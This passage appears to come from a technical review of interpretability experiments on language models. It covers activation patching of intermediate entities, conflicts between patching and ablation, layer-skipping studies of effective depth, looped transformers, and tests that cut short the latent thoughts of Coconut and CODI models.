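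They built a substitute for the model's MLPs out of 30 million features, units that often respond to a single recognisable concept. They traced a chain in the substitute from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features to features that promote the word "Austin". They then tested the chain in the real model by setting groups of features to negative multiples of their normal values. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" group but hardly affected the group that promotes naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals.

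The researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". When the replacement wasn't a US state, they sometimes had to activate its features more strongly before the answer changed.

This is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate state, but it doesn't show that the model needs that state, because the same analysis found a direct route from Dallas to Austin operating alongside the two-step one. The researchers also chose how strongly to activate the new features, whereas an ordinary patch copies a state that the model produced. Lindsey and colleagues present a selection of successes, and their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

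*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* repeats the study on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the model's own MLP neurons in place of learned features. For the Dallas question, Arora, Wu and colleagues traced 257 influential neurons, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups that matched the ones in Claude. Multiplying a group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and suppressing the "Texas" group produced capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, rescaling one neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital. There is thus evidence for the same intermediate step from two models and two methods. But rescaling is a weaker test than the California swap because it doesn't supply the identity of another state.

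The technique has also worked on images. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) showed a vision-language model the Canadian flag and asked which administrative division contains that country's capital. Swapping only the components related to the country changed the answer from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica". The same kind of swap failed on a question about the code of the airport serving the capital. Replacing the whole internal state produced the target answer every time, but that result is much less informative because a full replacement also transfers everything else the donor run computed.

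Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, patched the intermediate state in both directions. A model fine-tuned to learn that someone is now a citizen of Japan can repeat this fact, but when asked for the head of state of that person's country, it often names the leader of their old country. Shi took the original model's state after reading "This is about Japan" and put it at the end of the phrase describing the person's country. On 213 questions of this type, the swap raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy to about 0.55, from between 0.21 and 0.28 depending on the fine-tuning method. Swapping in a state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave an accuracy of at most 0.20.

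Shi also trained models so that this state matched the new country from the start. Putting the old country back lowered their accuracy from just over 0.5 to between 0.12 and 0.31. The answers therefore follow the state in both directions, though the fall may be due to false information, as in the Sudoku experiment.

In the unedited models, patching in a country helped only in the early to middle layers and had no effect in late ones. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, found a matching pattern in questions such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" The model identifies John Lennon in early layers and looks up Yoko Ono in later ones. When it answered wrongly, they copied a state from a later layer back into an earlier layer of the same prompt, so that the second lookup had more layers left. This could correct up to 66 percent of the wrong answers.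 This figure is an upper limit because it assumes the best choice of layers for each question.

### How small a patch is enough

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, patched 12 neurons at a time in three small language models. To answer one question, a model had to get from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Copying in the neurons' values from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" made the model answer "Simba" instead of "Scar". Among the questions each model could answer, patching made the reply begin with the middle entity, as with Simba here, in 9 of 11, 9 of 11 and 8 of 10 cases. Patching random neurons never had this effect.

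Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Patching one to four neurons was often enough to make the model prefer the middle entity. In 17 of the 28 cases where patching the full group worked, two subsets with no neurons in common each worked alone. A patch can therefore show that a group is sufficient even when many other groups would have been too.

Part of the effect was disruption, since values from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the model's preference for the correct answer. The copied neurons may also simply promote the word "Simba", because it is the final answer to the donor question. So the experiment doesn't establish that the model normally gets to Scar by way of Simba.

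### How often answers run through the middle entity

Nobody has a general figure, and results vary greatly with the type of question. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) looked for the intermediate result in Llama 3 3B with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to earlier states to see which words they make most likely. They scored each example by how highly the intermediate result ranked, with 1 for first place and 0.5 for second. Of the examples the model answered correctly, 82 percent fell clearly at one end, scoring either below 0.1 or at least 0.5.

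When the model was asked for the Spanish translation of a word's opposite, the opposite nearly always appeared in its internal states before the answer, but when it was asked for the birth year of a film's director, the director almost never did. The intermediate result tended to be missing in tasks where a single fixed shift could turn the input's vector into the answer's (r² = 0.65 across tasks), which suggests that the model had learned those pairs as direct associations. Whether the intermediate result appeared was only weakly related to the model's accuracy on a task (r² = 0.22).

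Since the logit lens only reads states, they also patched between tasks that share a first step. For example, the donor task might be to translate the opposite of "philosophical" into German ("practical", then "praktisch"), and the receiving task to translate the opposite of "bogus" into Spanish ("authentic", then "auténtico"). If the state holds only the opposite, the patched model should give the Spanish word for "practical". On average, patching lowered the original answer's score by 0.95 and raised the predicted Spanish word's score by 0.20, but it also raised the score of the donor's German answer by 0.24. So the state passes on the opposite, along with either the German answer or the instruction to translate into German. Effects were smaller in the tasks that go from a product to its company and then to the company's headquarters or chief executive, even where the company was readable.

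Another approach is to ask questions that a model can hardly answer without the middle entity. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) kept only questions whose first and last entities never appeared together in 4.8 billion documents. They measured how often a model that knew both facts could combine them without writing down the middle step. The best models of the time succeeded about 80 percent of the time when the middle entity was a country and about 5 percent when it was a year. The country figure is based on at most 166 of the 7,232 questions. In an earlier dataset, 85 percent of the questions were open to shortcuts, so a correct answer to one of those is weak evidence that the model used the middle entity.

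*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) ruled out memorised answers by fine-tuning models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts about fictional people, such as who is married to whom and who was born where. The models recalled each fact but did no better than chance at combining two of them without written reasoning. They succeeded when both facts had appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, and often when one was a real fact from pretraining. For example, a model might learn that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python and then correctly name the creator of Kevin's favourite language.

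Those successes are strong evidence of a hidden middle step, because no training text could have linked Kevin to Python's creator. They also show that results depend heavily on the setting, so a researcher could overestimate the ability after testing only real facts, or conclude that it doesn't exist after testing only invented ones.

### When every patch works and no ablation does

Patching and ablation can disagree about the same component even if both experiments are sound. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for a simplified network that chooses between answers A and B. Several components, called carriers, each add a term to a score, and the network answers A if the score is positive and B if it is negative:

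s(x) = β₁α₁(x) + β₂α₂(x) + … + the rest.

Here αᵢ(x) is how active carrier i is on input x, and βᵢ is its fixed influence on the score. Take a donor x_A with a positive score and a receiver x_B with a negative one. Patching carrier i from the donor into the receiver changes the receiver's score by

βᵢ[αᵢ(x_A) − αᵢ(x_B)],

while ablating it, which here means deleting its term, changes the score by

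−βᵢαᵢ(x_B).

Patching measures the contrast between the two inputs, and ablation measures the carrier's level on one of them. Neither quantity limits the other. Every single patch flips the decision and no single ablation does if, for every carrier,

−βᵢαᵢ(x_B) < |s(x_B)| < βᵢ[αᵢ(x_A) − αᵢ(x_B)].

Khemais's construction satisfies this with two carriers, each with β = 1 and a value of 1 on the donor and −0.5 on the receiver. Nothing else contributes to the score.

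| Run | Carrier 1 | Carrier 2 | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | 1 | 1 | 2 | A |
| Receiver | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | B |
| Receiver, carrier 1 patched | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| Receiver, carrier 1 ablated | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | B |
| Receiver, both ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 | undecided |

In the inequality, the ablation changes the score by 0.5 and the patch changes it by 1.5, so only the patch exceeds the 1 needed to reach zero. The patch has a larger effect because it replaces weak evidence for B with strong evidence for A, while the ablation only removes the weak evidence. A researcher would therefore call each carrier decisive after running only patches, but dispensable after running only single ablations. Nothing in this network adjusts to the ablation, so self-repair, a common explanation for such conflicts, does not explain this one.

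Khemais found a milder version of the conflict in a trained transformer. The network had to look up a key's value, and one of two markers showed whether the key was written plainly or in a fixed code. Patching the output of the first layer's MLP gave a median recovery of 1.043 and switched 85 percent of answers. After Khemais ablated the weights that produce this output, the network still answered 57 percent of the coded prompts correctly. Almost all of its errors came from reading the coded key as plain, so the ablation had removed the decoding and left the lookup intact.

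The theorem assumes that the carriers' terms add up and that removing one leaves the others unchanged. In real networks, later components respond to the change. Across 39 ablations in Khemais's small transformers, the simplified model's predictions got worse as these interactions grew (a rank correlation of −0.83).

The opposite conflict also occurs. In another of Yavuz's experiments, a small model chose between two options for a country's capital. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right option by 27 percent, but replacing their values with those from other questions changed almost nothing, even when the correct option in the other question had the opposite letter. The neurons' typical activation was 2.53 and varied by only about 0.12 between questions, so the model relied on a nearly constant signal that had no detectable connection to which city was the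 answer.

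## Skipping layers

To skip a layer, a researcher leaves out the update it adds to the residual stream. If f stands for layer l's attention and MLP outputs together, the normal computation is

h(l) = h(l − 1) + f(h(l − 1)).

Skipping sets f(h(l − 1)) to zero, so the next layer receives h(l − 1) unchanged.

Skipping a layer tests whether the answer depends on what that layer computes, not on information already in the residual stream. Suppose that by layer 10 a model has written the sum 86 at the closing bracket of "(34 + 52) × 7 =". Skipping layer 12 leaves the 86 in place, so the answer may stay the same even if it depends on the sum. Skipping is also a zero ablation of the layer's update, and zero may not be a neutral value.

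Veit, Wilber and Belongie reported in 2016 that deleting single layers from residual networks for image recognition barely reduced accuracy. They compared such networks to ensembles of shallower ones. Language models are similarly robust. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) cites a study in which removing half of a model's layers had little effect on a multiple-choice test of knowledge but a larger effect on mathematics. Csordás and colleagues measured which later computations use a layer's result, whereas the earlier studies measured how many layers a model can lose.

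### Measuring the effect on later layers

Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run a prompt and record the residual stream after every layer.
2. Run the prompt again without layer s, and let the later layers compute from the altered stream.
3. For each later layer, compare its update u in the normal run with its update u′ in the altered run: relative change = ‖u − u′‖ / ‖u‖, where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector.
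4. Take the largest value over all token positions and prompts.

If a later layer normally adds (3, 4) but adds (3, 1) after the skip, the difference has length 3 and the normal update has length 5, so the relative change is 0.6. Csordás and colleagues also measured how much the output probabilities changed.

The effect of skipping a layer propagates through later layers. If layer 5 affects layer 20 only through layer 10, skipping layer 5 still changes layer 20's update. To isolate direct effects, a local version of the test subtracts layer 5's update from the input to one later layer at a time and leaves everything else as it was in the normal run. Layer 10's update would then change, but layer 20's would not.

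Another variant tests whether later tokens reuse a layer's result. The researcher skips the layer only up to a chosen position in the text and measures the effect only after it. The layer runs normally at the later positions, so any change there must have come through attention to earlier ones. For the last layers, a small effect is partly due to how few layers remain to attend to their output. No layer follows the final one, so skipping it at earlier positions can't change anything at later ones.

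### What late layers do

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 70B and ten grade-school problems from GSM8K. Skipping a layer in the first half of the network strongly changed what later layers computed, while skipping one in the second half changed it little. Yet skipping a late layer changed the output probabilities about as much as skipping an early one. In the future-token test, skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top.

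Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the layers mostly refines the next-token prediction and does not produce intermediate results for later use. The logit lens supports this, since its predictions start to converge on the final ones at about the same depth. Llama 3.1 8B and 405B behaved similarly, and the pattern was weaker in the Qwen 3 models. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers made little use of one another's results from earlier positions, but the model began to use all of them at around layer 40.

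### Small averages and rare inputs

Csordás and colleagues took the maximum effect of skipping a layer instead of the mean because some late layers might matter only rarely. If a layer is essential for 2 percent of problems and irrelevant to the rest, skipping it lowers accuracy by at most 2 points, even though the model fails every problem that needs it. The maximum can reveal such a layer only if the sample includes one of those problems, and ten random prompts have only an 18 percent chance of including one. The maximum can also make a layer look important because of a single unusual token.

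The choice of task can hide an effect in the same way. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) removed one layer at a time from several models. Some removals sharply reduced performance in mathematics and programming, while summarisation stayed largely stable. The layers that mattered most differed between models and tasks. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that early layers matter most for likelihood scores and retrieval, while middle and deep layers are essential for reasoning and generating text. Removing a deep layer can therefore leave a model's likelihood scores almost unchanged while greatly reducing its ability to reason.

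*Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026) searched for a different sequence of layers for each input, skipping some layers and repeating others. The search often found a sequence that gave the right answer and was shorter than the full network. This is evidence that the model could produce that answer without the skipped layers. But a search that tries many sequences and keeps the successful ones will overstate how often any fixed set of layers is unnecessary.

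### Whether harder problems use more depth

If a model solves a problem by building on intermediate results, longer problems should make more use of late layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect e(l) on future tokens:

d = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l).

In a four-layer network with effects of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the score is 2, and reversing the order of the effects makes it 3. The score did not rise with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems or with the number of facts a question chained together. Each difficulty level had 20 examples.

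Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the tests to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and versions trained for long written reasoning. Skipping again had much weaker effects in the second half of the network, whatever the model's size. They also estimated the depth at which each model switches from computing to refining, and found that it did not consistently increase with harder tasks or reasoning training. These estimates came from reading the states, not from skipping, and they depend heavily on the measure. For Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K, the three measures gave 73, 91 and 94 percent of the network's depth. For one small model, one measure gave 7 percent on GSM8K but 75 and 89 percent on the other two tasks.

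Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, object that both studies averaged over all the tokens in an answer. Most tokens in a worked solution are easy to predict, so the average could hide the use of more layers on the few hard ones. Their own tests used stories about family relations, with one-word answers such as "grandson", and varied the number of relations a model had to combine. With the logit lens, they found that some larger models reached plausible answers several layers earlier on easy stories than on hard ones. In patching experiments, models generally used more layers to combine information across tokens when they had more relations to combine. The evidence was limited for pretrained models and clearer after fine-tuning on the task.

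Csordás and colleagues also found that small transformers trained from scratch on arithmetic used more depth for later steps, so the architecture allows this. The language models in all three studies date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models solve much harder problems without writing out their working and may use their layers differently.

### Grown models and protein models

Training can change how much a model relies on its late layers. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) trained 24-layer models by starting with four layers and repeatedly inserting copies of layers from the middle. Skipping late layers did more damage in these models than in one trained at full depth from the start. When the change could propagate, skipping the second layer of a four-layer block caused the most disruption, often in the layer immediately after it. The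 local test showed that the third layer of each block reads directly from almost all earlier layers.

The better of two growing methods raised accuracy on simple reasoning tasks, such as tracking the values of variables, from 34.8 to 47.3 percent. Greater use of late layers may not explain the gain, because another method, which shrinks the normalised input to deeper layers, lowered the depth score and still raised accuracy on those tasks to 44.4 percent. That method did worse than the baseline on word problems.

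*From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) reports skip tests on 26 protein models from seven families. Many of these models fill in masked amino acids using context from both sides, so they have no "future" tokens. For these, the researchers masked 15 percent of each sequence, skipped a layer at a random subset of positions, and measured the effect on masked positions outside that subset. Late layers usually had little influence, and in most families this pattern was stronger in larger models.

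ESM3, which takes both a protein's sequence and its three-dimensional structure as input, was an exception because its early layers had the weakest effects. In the first 60 percent of its layers, the states for a protein's sequence closely resembled those for its structure, so these layers may mainly convert both inputs to a common form.

### Skipping loops

Looped transformers, also called recurrent-depth transformers, apply the same layers repeatedly. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which describes the Ouro models, defines a model with t loops as

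output = readout(M(M(… M(embedding) …))), with M applied t times.

M is the whole stack of layers, and the readout turns the final state into scores for the next token. When t = 1, the model is an ordinary transformer. *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) found that looped models rely on late layers much as depth-grown models do.

Researchers usually skip loops by stopping early and sending the current state to the readout. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) does this with one to four loops of Ouro, and argues that keeping the weights fixed isolates the contribution of recurrence. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (Dau, Khuat and Nguyen, 2026) explains that such a comparison can mislead because stopping early reduces both the number of block applications and the number of distinct ones, and may also give the readout a kind of state it never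 received in training.

They separated these effects in Sona, their own small mathematics model. In training, Sona always applied one block four times and then another block four times. The loss below is in nats, and lower is better.

| Run | Block applications | Distinct applications | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the first application | 1 | 1 | 2.64 |
| Repeat the first application | 8 | 1 | 1.96 |
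| Run the first four, then repeat the fourth | 8 | 4 | 2.00 |
| Normal | 8 | 8 | 1.22 |

Stopping after one application raised the loss by 1.43 nats, so the model gave the correct tokens about a quarter of their normal probability, on a geometric average. Repeating the first application removed 48 percent of this increase. Using four distinct applications instead of one removed no more of it, and only running the second block removed the rest.

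Dau and colleagues conclude that nearly half of the apparent benefit of depth is not due to depth, but the control does not support so strong a conclusion. A block's four applications share their weights and differ only in a learned marker of the iteration number, so the control shows only that the different markers bring no benefit. The repetitions may still be useful iterative computation, because each one works on the output of the previous one.

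### When skipping changes the scale

Skipping a layer can also do damage merely by changing the length of the residual stream state. Later layers and the readout usually rescale a state to a standard length before using it. Suppose the state is (6, 8), where the 6 is evidence about the answer and the 8 is a constant that one layer adds on every input. The state's length is 10, so rescaling it to length 1 reduces the evidence to 0.6. If the researcher skips the layer that adds the 8, the state is (6, 0) and the evidence becomes 1 after rescaling. Every later computation may therefore change, even though the skipped layer supplied no information about the input. Replacing the layer's update with its mean update would have avoided this.

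Dau and colleagues measured one consequence of such shifts, miscalibrated confidence. At each depth, they corrected the model's overall confidence by dividing all the output scores by a single fitted number, the temperature. This removed 26 percent of Sona's apparent loss from stopping early. The problem also affects ordinary transformers. When the researchers kept only the first 4 of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's 28 layers, miscalibration accounted for 16.5 percent of the damage on general text. These figures are lower bounds, because a temperature can't correct other kinds of mismatch.

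The cause in Sona was training at a single depth. Dau and colleagues trained it for 1,000 more steps, stopping after a random number of applications at each step. The gap in loss between one and eight applications fell from 1.40 to 0.12 nats, and the share of the gap due to miscalibration fell from 29.9 to 5.1 percent. The same amount of extra training at fixed depth left the gap at 1.39 nats. A gap can also shrink because the full-depth run gets worse, so researchers should report both losses.

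*Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model trained only with two passes is usable only with two. Ouro should be less vulnerable to this problem, because its training objective scores the output of every loop.

Extra loops can still lower a model's loss substantially. Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model trained with varying numbers of loops, had almost no calibration problem, and its loss fell by 1.84 nats between 1 loop and 32. Nearly all of that drop came from the first 16 loops, and later updates were very small.

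Which loops are changed can matter more than the total number of loops. *Mimir* (2026) studies a model with separate low-level and high-level modules. Changing the number of low-level cycles reduced accuracy gradually, but changing the number of high-level cycles made the model fail, even when the total depth stayed the same. Stopping earlier can also improve the answer. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) describes "latent overthinking", in which later loops overwrite useful intermediate states.

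A loop can also repair damage done in an earlier loop, because the same weights run again on a state that still contains most of the input. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) removed one concept's direction from Ouro's state at the second loop, and all 42 correct answers stayed correct because later loops rebuilt the missing content. Removing ten directions at the same loop left only 6 of the 42 answers correct.

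## Skipping latent thoughts in language models

Unlike a looped model, a model that reasons in latent thoughts runs a new forward pass for each thought, so a researcher can skip thoughts by making the model answer sooner.

### How Coconut and CODI learn

Most skipping tests use one of two training methods, Coconut (2024) and CODI (2025). In both, a marker opens the latent reasoning. The model then runs a forward pass, takes the final-layer state h(t) at the last position, and turns it into the next input:

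e(t + 1) = g(h(t)).

In Coconut, g leaves the state unchanged, while in CODI it is a small trained network. After a fixed number of thoughts, often six, an end-of-thought marker returns the model to ordinary text.

Coconut starts from a model that writes out its steps, and replaces those steps in stages. Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, describes a version of this curriculum. At stage k, latent thoughts replace the first k written steps, with c thoughts per step, and the model learns to write the remaining steps and the answer. The loss is

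L = −Σ log p(token | earlier tokens, latent thoughts),

summed over the written tokens only. Take "(3 + 4) × 2", with the steps "3 + 4 = 7" and "7 × 2 = 14", and let c be 1. At stage 1, a single thought replaces the first step and the model still writes the second. At stage 2, two thoughts replace both steps and the model writes only 14. Nothing in the loss requires the first thought to hold a 7.

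CODI trains one model in two roles. As the teacher, the model writes the steps and the answer, and as the student, it produces latent thoughts and then the answer. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) describes a loss with three parts: the teacher's errors on the steps and the answer, the student's errors on the answer, and the distance between the teacher's and the student's hidden states just before the answer. The third part pushes the student towards the state that written reasoning would have produced, but doesn't constrain how the student reaches it.

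With either method, the positions that produce the answer can attend to both the question and the thoughts. Unless training prevents it, a model can therefore learn to answer from the question without using its thoughts.

### Ending the thoughts early

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, inserted the end-of-thought marker after 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 thoughts and compared each answer with the one the model gave after all six. The first match is the smallest number of thoughts that gives the full-length answer. The stable match is the smallest number after which the answer no longer changes. Suppose a model answers as follows:

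| Thoughts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 30 | 40 | 70 | 40 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The first match is at 2 and the stable match is at 4. The first match can occur by chance, especially when a question has only two possible answers. Both measures compare the model with itself, so they measure whether the thoughts change the answer, not whether they improve it.

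Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained GPT-2 small and Llama-3.2-1B with both methods on an enlarged version of the arithmetic dataset GSM8K and on two logic datasets, PrOntoQA and ProsQA. The logic tasks give a network of category statements, such as "every cat is a mammal", and ask which category something belongs to. On these tasks, the latent models almost always gave their final answer without any thoughts, while models trained to write their reasoning needed 47 to 98 percent of it. On arithmetic, the latent models needed some of their thoughts, but a smaller share than the models that wrote their reasoning needed of their steps.

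The logic result is surprising because Coconut does so well on ProsQA. With GPT-2 small it scored 98.0 percent, compared with 74.2 for written reasoning and 76.0 for a model trained to answer immediately. Coconut's developers had suggested that its thoughts explore several paths through the network at once. To find the source of the advantage, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could each answer immediately, after written steps or after latent thoughts, using the same data for all three modes. On the logic tasks, latent thoughts changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points compared with answering immediately. The advantage therefore seems to come from training on reasoning steps, much as latent steps helped the recommender system during training but were unnecessary afterwards.

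Latent thoughts raised arithmetic scores by 5.9 points in one of these models and 0.9 in another, and lowered them by 0.3 and 2.4 points in the other two. Yet the ordinary latent models gave different arithmetic answers when their thoughts ended early. A trained model can depend on its thoughts partly because it never learned to answer without them.

### Content and computing steps

Skipping a thought removes both its content and a position at which every layer would have processed the question again. Later positions can read that position's keys and values, so even an uninformative token may help. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) cites research in which training with a special pause token improved reasoning. According to *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025), meaningless filler tokens can replace written reasoning if the model has trained with them, but accuracy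 fell in a 2023 test that substituted dots without such training.

A skipping test therefore needs a third condition, with dummy tokens in place of the thoughts, a control that researchers also use in image tasks:

effect of content = accuracy with thoughts − accuracy with dummies

effect of extra positions = accuracy with dummies − accuracy with neither.

If accuracy is 36 percent with the latent thoughts, 30 percent with dummy thoughts in their place and 8 percent with the thoughts skipped, then skipping lowers accuracy by 28 points, 6 from losing the content and 22 from losing the extra positions. Without the dummy condition, a researcher might attribute all 28 points to reasoning in the thoughts.

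Replacing latent thoughts with dummy tokens removes some of the computation. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so a chain of computation in an ordinary forward pass can be at most 12 layers long. Each latent thought sends the last layer's output back to the first layer, so six thoughts allow a chain of up to 84 layers. With dummy tokens, the maximum is 12 again. This loss of depth can't be separated from the loss of content, because the content of a thought carries earlier results into the next pass.

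The choice of dummy matters too, as a study of chess shows. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, trained Qwen3-14B to write a five-part analysis of a chess position and then name a move. A Coconut-style curriculum replaced the first two parts with four latent thoughts, and reinforcement learning then rewarded legal, strong moves. Kshirsagar filled the four slots in different ways and counted legal moves on 100 positions:

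| In the four slots | Legal moves before reinforcement learning | Legal moves after |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48% | 58% |
| One average thought, the same for every board | 48% | 58% |
| Random vectors of matching length | 48% | 60% |
| Nothing (slots removed) | 44% | 57% |
| Padding tokens | 39% | 53% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

Replacing the thoughts with an average or with noise made no measurable difference, even in a larger test of the final model on 1,000 positions. In that larger test, removing the slots caused a small but statistically significant fall in performance. The thoughts contained little information that could be lost, since they were nearly the same for different boards, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction). Padding did more harm than removing the slots, probably because the model had learned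 to ignore padding tokens and now had to attend to them. Testing only with zeros would have led to the conclusion that the thoughts were essential.

Kshirsagar argues that reinforcement learning made the model more robust to disrupted thoughts, not more reliant on them. The evidence about the thoughts' content is strong, but the evidence for greater robustness comes mainly from replacing the thoughts with zeros. In that test, the model kept 16 percent of its legal moves after reinforcement learning and 2 percent before, and each figure comes from a single training run. The model also still wrote three parts of its analysis after the thoughts, so it could do much of its reasoning there and needed the thoughts for less than most Coconut models do.

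### Controls for recurrence and curriculum

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) compares Coconut and CODI with two control models. The pause control follows Coconut's curriculum, but its six slots hold learned tokens that are the same for every question, so no state feeds back into the model. The mixed-stage control keeps the feedback but uses a different curriculum stage for 30 percent of its training updates. Aswal and colleagues trained all four models on ProsQA and, separately, on GSM8K arithmetic.

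The paper first examines patterns that other researchers had interpreted as signs of reasoning. On ProsQA, Coconut gives increasing probability to the categories that lead to the target as its thoughts progress, which resembles a search through the network of categories. The pause control, which has no feedback, produced the same pattern. The GPT-2 version of the mixed-stage control has feedback but reversed the pattern. On arithmetic, the logit lens found a correct intermediate result at 42 percent of CODI's thought positions and 62 percent of the pause control's.

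Dilgren and Wiegreffe could also decode a complete correct solution from the thoughts in 65 to 93 percent of the arithmetic problems that the models got right. The solution is therefore often readable, but these controls limit what follows from that, because intermediate results can be readable even in a model whose thoughts never feed into one another.

Aswal and colleagues then removed all the thoughts at test time without replacing them with dummy tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after removal.

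| Model | ProsQA, GPT-2 small | Arithmetic, GPT-2 small | Arithmetic, Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 → 97.8 | 35.7 → 7.7 | 33.2 → 12.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 → 80.0 | 41.8 → 25.6 | 44.6 → 23.5 |
| Pause control | 95.4 → 95.6 | 26.4 → 21.4 | 26.8 → 3.9 |
| Mixed-stage control | 96.0 → 91.8 | 30.8 → 39.1 | 51.7 → 49.4 |

On ProsQA, only the mixed-stage control got noticeably worse, and it did not get worse with Llama. On arithmetic, GPT-2 Coconut answered 471 of 1,319 problems correctly, and removing the thoughts made 391 of those answers wrong. This way of removing them therefore gave a probability of necessity of 0.83.

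Removing the GPT-2 mixed-stage control's latent thoughts improved its arithmetic accuracy, correcting 184 answers but making 74 correct ones wrong. The improvement may come from its training, which mixes in examples from other curriculum stages that have fewer thoughts or none and in which the model writes out its steps. With its thoughts removed, the model may have gone back to writing out steps, since its accuracy of 39.1 percent is close to the 41.9 percent of a GPT-2 model trained only on written reasoning.

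The Llama pause control is the clearest reason not to read too much into a skipping test. Removing its pause tokens lowered its score by 23 points, slightly more than removing Coconut's thoughts did. Those tokens are the same for every question, so the drop can't come from losing content that earlier passes fed back. The extra positions may themselves be useful, or the model may fail because it has never had to answer without them. A better estimate of what feedback adds is the difference between Coconut and the pause control when both keep their extra positions, which is 9.3 points for GPT-2 and 6.4 for Llama.

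### Tracing and steering the thoughts

To see whether the thoughts could determine an answer, Aswal and colleagues ran each model on a second question with a different answer and restored states from the original question. They measured recovery as

1 − KL(patched run) / KL(corrupted run),

where KL is the divergence from the original output, averaged over the tokens of the answer.

For GPT-2 Coconut on arithmetic, restoring all the thought positions reduced the average divergence from 10.2 to 3.2, while restoring the whole question reduced it only to 4.9. The answer largely followed the thoughts even though the model still had access to a different question. This is good evidence that these thoughts carry content the model uses. On ProsQA, restoring the thoughts barely reduced the divergence (15.3 to 14.2), while restoring the question reduced it to 1.6. For Llama Coconut on arithmetic,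 restoring the thoughts reduced the divergence only slightly (8.5 to 6.8), although removing them had caused a 21-point drop. Part of that drop probably came from the missing positions.

Aswal and colleagues also looked for the parts of a thought that matter most. They calculated how sensitive the loss was to small changes in each thought and found the few directions that accounted for 95 percent of this sensitivity. They then multiplied the thought's component along those directions by a factor α, where 0 deletes the component and a large value amplifies it. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of random directions.

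On arithmetic, deleting the sensitive directions cut GPT-2 Coconut's accuracy from 35.7 to 9.2 percent, while deleting random ones left it at 34.6. In the mixed-stage control, the same deletion cut accuracy from 30.8 to 9.9 percent, although removing the thoughts altogether raised it to 39.1. That model uses its thoughts when they are present, and damaging them causes wrong answers, but it is more accurate on average without them.

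Deletion changed almost nothing on ProsQA, but multiplying the sensitive component by 100 changed 34 percent of Coconut's answers, compared with 1 percent for random directions. Aswal and colleagues conclude that models use their latent thoughts to varying degrees. In their view, a model that answers correctly without its thoughts may still have been using them when they were present, because another circuit may take over when they are removed. They consider it more useful to ask how strongly the thoughts affect the answer and through which directions.

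The arithmetic results support this view well. The ProsQA results support it less, because a component never reaches a hundred times its normal size in practice, and multiplying it by 10 changed only 0.2 percent of Coconut's answers. The hundredfold test shows that the thoughts could affect the answer but doesn't establish that they normally do. Aswal and colleagues have somewhat better evidence from patching only the attention outputs at the thought positions, which had a small but measurable effect on ProsQA without amplifying anything.

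### Placeholders or steps?

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025), Zhang, Tang and colleagues concluded that Coconut's thoughts are placeholders. They trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and swapped thoughts between questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Accuracy never fell by more than 3.4 points. When they swapped written reasoning instead, it fell by 19 to 50 points.

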